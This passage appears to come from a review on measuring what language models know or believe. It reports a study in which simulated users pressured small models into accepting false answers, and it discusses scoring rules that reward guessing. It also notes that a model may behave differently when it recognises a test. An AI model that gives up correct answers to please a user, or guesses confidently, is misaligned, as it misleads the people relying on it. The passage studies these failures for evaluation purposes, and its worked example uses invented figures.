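Pressure can also come from a user who insists on a false answer. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) began with questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then contradicted the model, confidently asserted a false answer, repeated that answer and finally appealed to authority. Once the model accepted the false answer, the researchers saved the conversation and asked the question again, both in that conversation and in a new one. The table shows four of the eight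 small models they ran themselves.

| Model | Questions used | Accepted the false answer | Then correct in the same conversation | Then correct in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 313 | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 241 | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 287 | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 67 | 92.5% | 100.0% | 87.1% |

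The Llama and DeepSeek models gave in about equally often, but afterwards the DeepSeek model always returned to the right answer and the Llama model hardly ever did. Measuring only how often models give in would miss this difference. The last two columns also differ in how the final question was worded, so the researchers ran a stricter comparison on 46 cases from the Llama model, changing only the preceding conversation.

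| Conversation before the final question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All of it, including the false answer | 16 of 46 |
| The original question and the model's correct answer | 32 of 46 |
| The original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 of 46 |
| None | 41 of 46 |

Replacing the argument with a neutral acknowledgement clearly helped this model but made no clear difference for the Qwen and DeepSeek models tested.

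The right answers in new conversations show that the fact was still available, which is unsurprising because the model's weights hadn't changed and the researchers had chosen questions it answered correctly without pressure. It is harder to tell whether the model believed the false answer during the conversation. It may have been complying with the user, or it may have treated the user's claims as evidence. Asking it to use the answer for another purpose in the same conversation would help distinguish these explanations.

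A model can also fail to return to the true answer without endorsing the false one. In an earlier set of 126 cases from five models, 58 final replies were not correct. Only 20 of these repeated the false answer, while 36 abstained or hedged.

Resisting the user isn't always a sign of belief either, because someone who believes a fact should give it up when the evidence is good enough. Dutta and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the conversation whenever a model changed its answer and relied on two fresh attempts instead. On one set of 200 questions, the rule removed the last 2 persistent errors. But on another 200, where the user's correction was right, it reduced the number of correct final answers from 163 to 0.

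The wording of a contradiction also affects how often a model accepts a false answer. Three models accepted the false answer 13 to 29 percentage points less often, on average, when contradicted in 12 other ways than when given the standard contradiction. A single wording is therefore a poor basis for claims about how firmly a model holds its beliefs.

### Why scoring rules matter

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such scoring, like much of training, rewards models for guessing when they are uncertain. If a model has a chance *p* of being right and loses *k* points for a wrong answer, a guess earns on average

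$$p - k(1 - p)$$

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and abstaining scores zero. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, guessing raises its expected score whenever *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, the model should guess if it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 3 points, it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

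Suppose two models have each stored 40 of the 100 birthplaces in a test. The first abstains on the remaining 60, while the second guesses "London" for each and is right 12 times.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 52 | 48 | 0 | 52 | 4 |
| Abstains | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

The two models have stored the same facts, but which one scores higher depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Without a penalty, the 12 lucky guesses look like knowledge, and the 48 wrong answers could look like false beliefs. A penalty can instead hide knowledge by leading models to abstain on facts they have stored. Evaluators should therefore report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

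Asking a model the same question several times can expose guesses. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* describes a chatbot that gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation and three different birthdays, all wrong. Such variation suggests that the model had no settled answer. Evaluators need to sample the replies, though, because greedy decoding will give the same answer each time even if it is a guess.

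### A worked procedure

Because of these problems, evaluators need several tests, each compensating for a weakness in the others. The table shows invented results for five such tests on the model in the running example.

| Test | What the evaluator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Samples 20 short answers to "What is the capital of France?" | 16 "Paris", 1 "Lyon", 3 generic or unsure |
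| Hard rivals | Searches for the most probable wrong cities | "Paris" leads "Lyon", the strongest, by 2.6 |
| Swapped subject | Measures the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" for France, then for Italy | +4.2 for France, −3.4 for Italy |
| Paraphrases | Repeats the comparison with rivals in 10 other wordings | "Paris" leads in 9 |
| Further inference | Sets 10 tasks that depend on the capital but don't name it, for each country | 8 rely on Paris for France, 9 on Rome for Italy |

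Evaluators should ask a direct question instead of giving the model an unfinished sentence, because a vague continuation is weak evidence of what the model believes. They must also test the question with a different subject, because a model that habitually says "Paris" could still prefer it to rival answers and repeat it across paraphrases. Here the model correctly prefers "Rome" to "Paris" when the question is about Italy. Evaluators who add reversed questions, which give the answer and ask for the subject, should report those results separately.

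To test whether the model uses the fact in further inference, Ren and colleagues suggest asking it for directions from the south of France to the capital. The evaluator should also swap the subject, for example by asking for directions to the capital of Italy. If the model still gives directions to Paris, its answer for France is no evidence that it used the fact. For an implanted claim, the evaluator should also repeat the tasks after a challenge, since prompted claims often survived the tasks but not the challenge.

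The evaluator should report the five results separately. An average of 80% could come from a model that does fairly well on everything or from one that fails every inference but gets everything else right, and only the first is a good candidate for having the belief.

| Pattern of results | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The right answer does well on all five tests | Believes the right answer |
| Direct replies are generic, unsure or wrong, but the right answer appears in other wordings and changes correctly with the subject | Has stored the right answer |
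| A wrong answer does well on all five tests in place of the right one | Believes the wrong answer, and may still have stored the right one |
| The right answer appears, but also for swapped subjects | Cannot tell |
| No test favours the right answer | Cannot tell |

The model in the example fits the first row, even though it ranks "a" first after the unfinished sentence. An edited model could fit the third row if it relies on the new answer in every task but a prefix can still bring back the old one. Saying "Lyon" would then be a mistake rather than a lie, because a lie has to contradict what the model believes, and a model can store the right answer without believing it.

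No pattern in the table supports "doesn't have the fact", because another prompt might still bring it out. To show that developers have erased a fact, evaluators need to compare the model with one that never learned it, as TOFU does. Such a model is easy to make when the facts are about invented authors, but for facts in ordinary training data it could require retraining a large model from scratch.

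The procedure doesn't set how many successful inferences are enough for belief, so the evaluator must decide whether, for example, 8 out of 10 is enough, or 6. A model could also have learned separately that trains to the French capital go to Paris, so the tasks should be unusual enough that it is unlikely to have seen them. A model may also answer differently if it recognises a test, which is one reason Ren and colleagues avoided placeholder names like "ABC Company" in their prompts.

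Philosophers who doubt that models have beliefs, as Shanahan does for bare models, don't have to accept the word "believes" in the table. Their doubts don't change the test results, but they do matter when deciding whether a model's false answer can be a lie.
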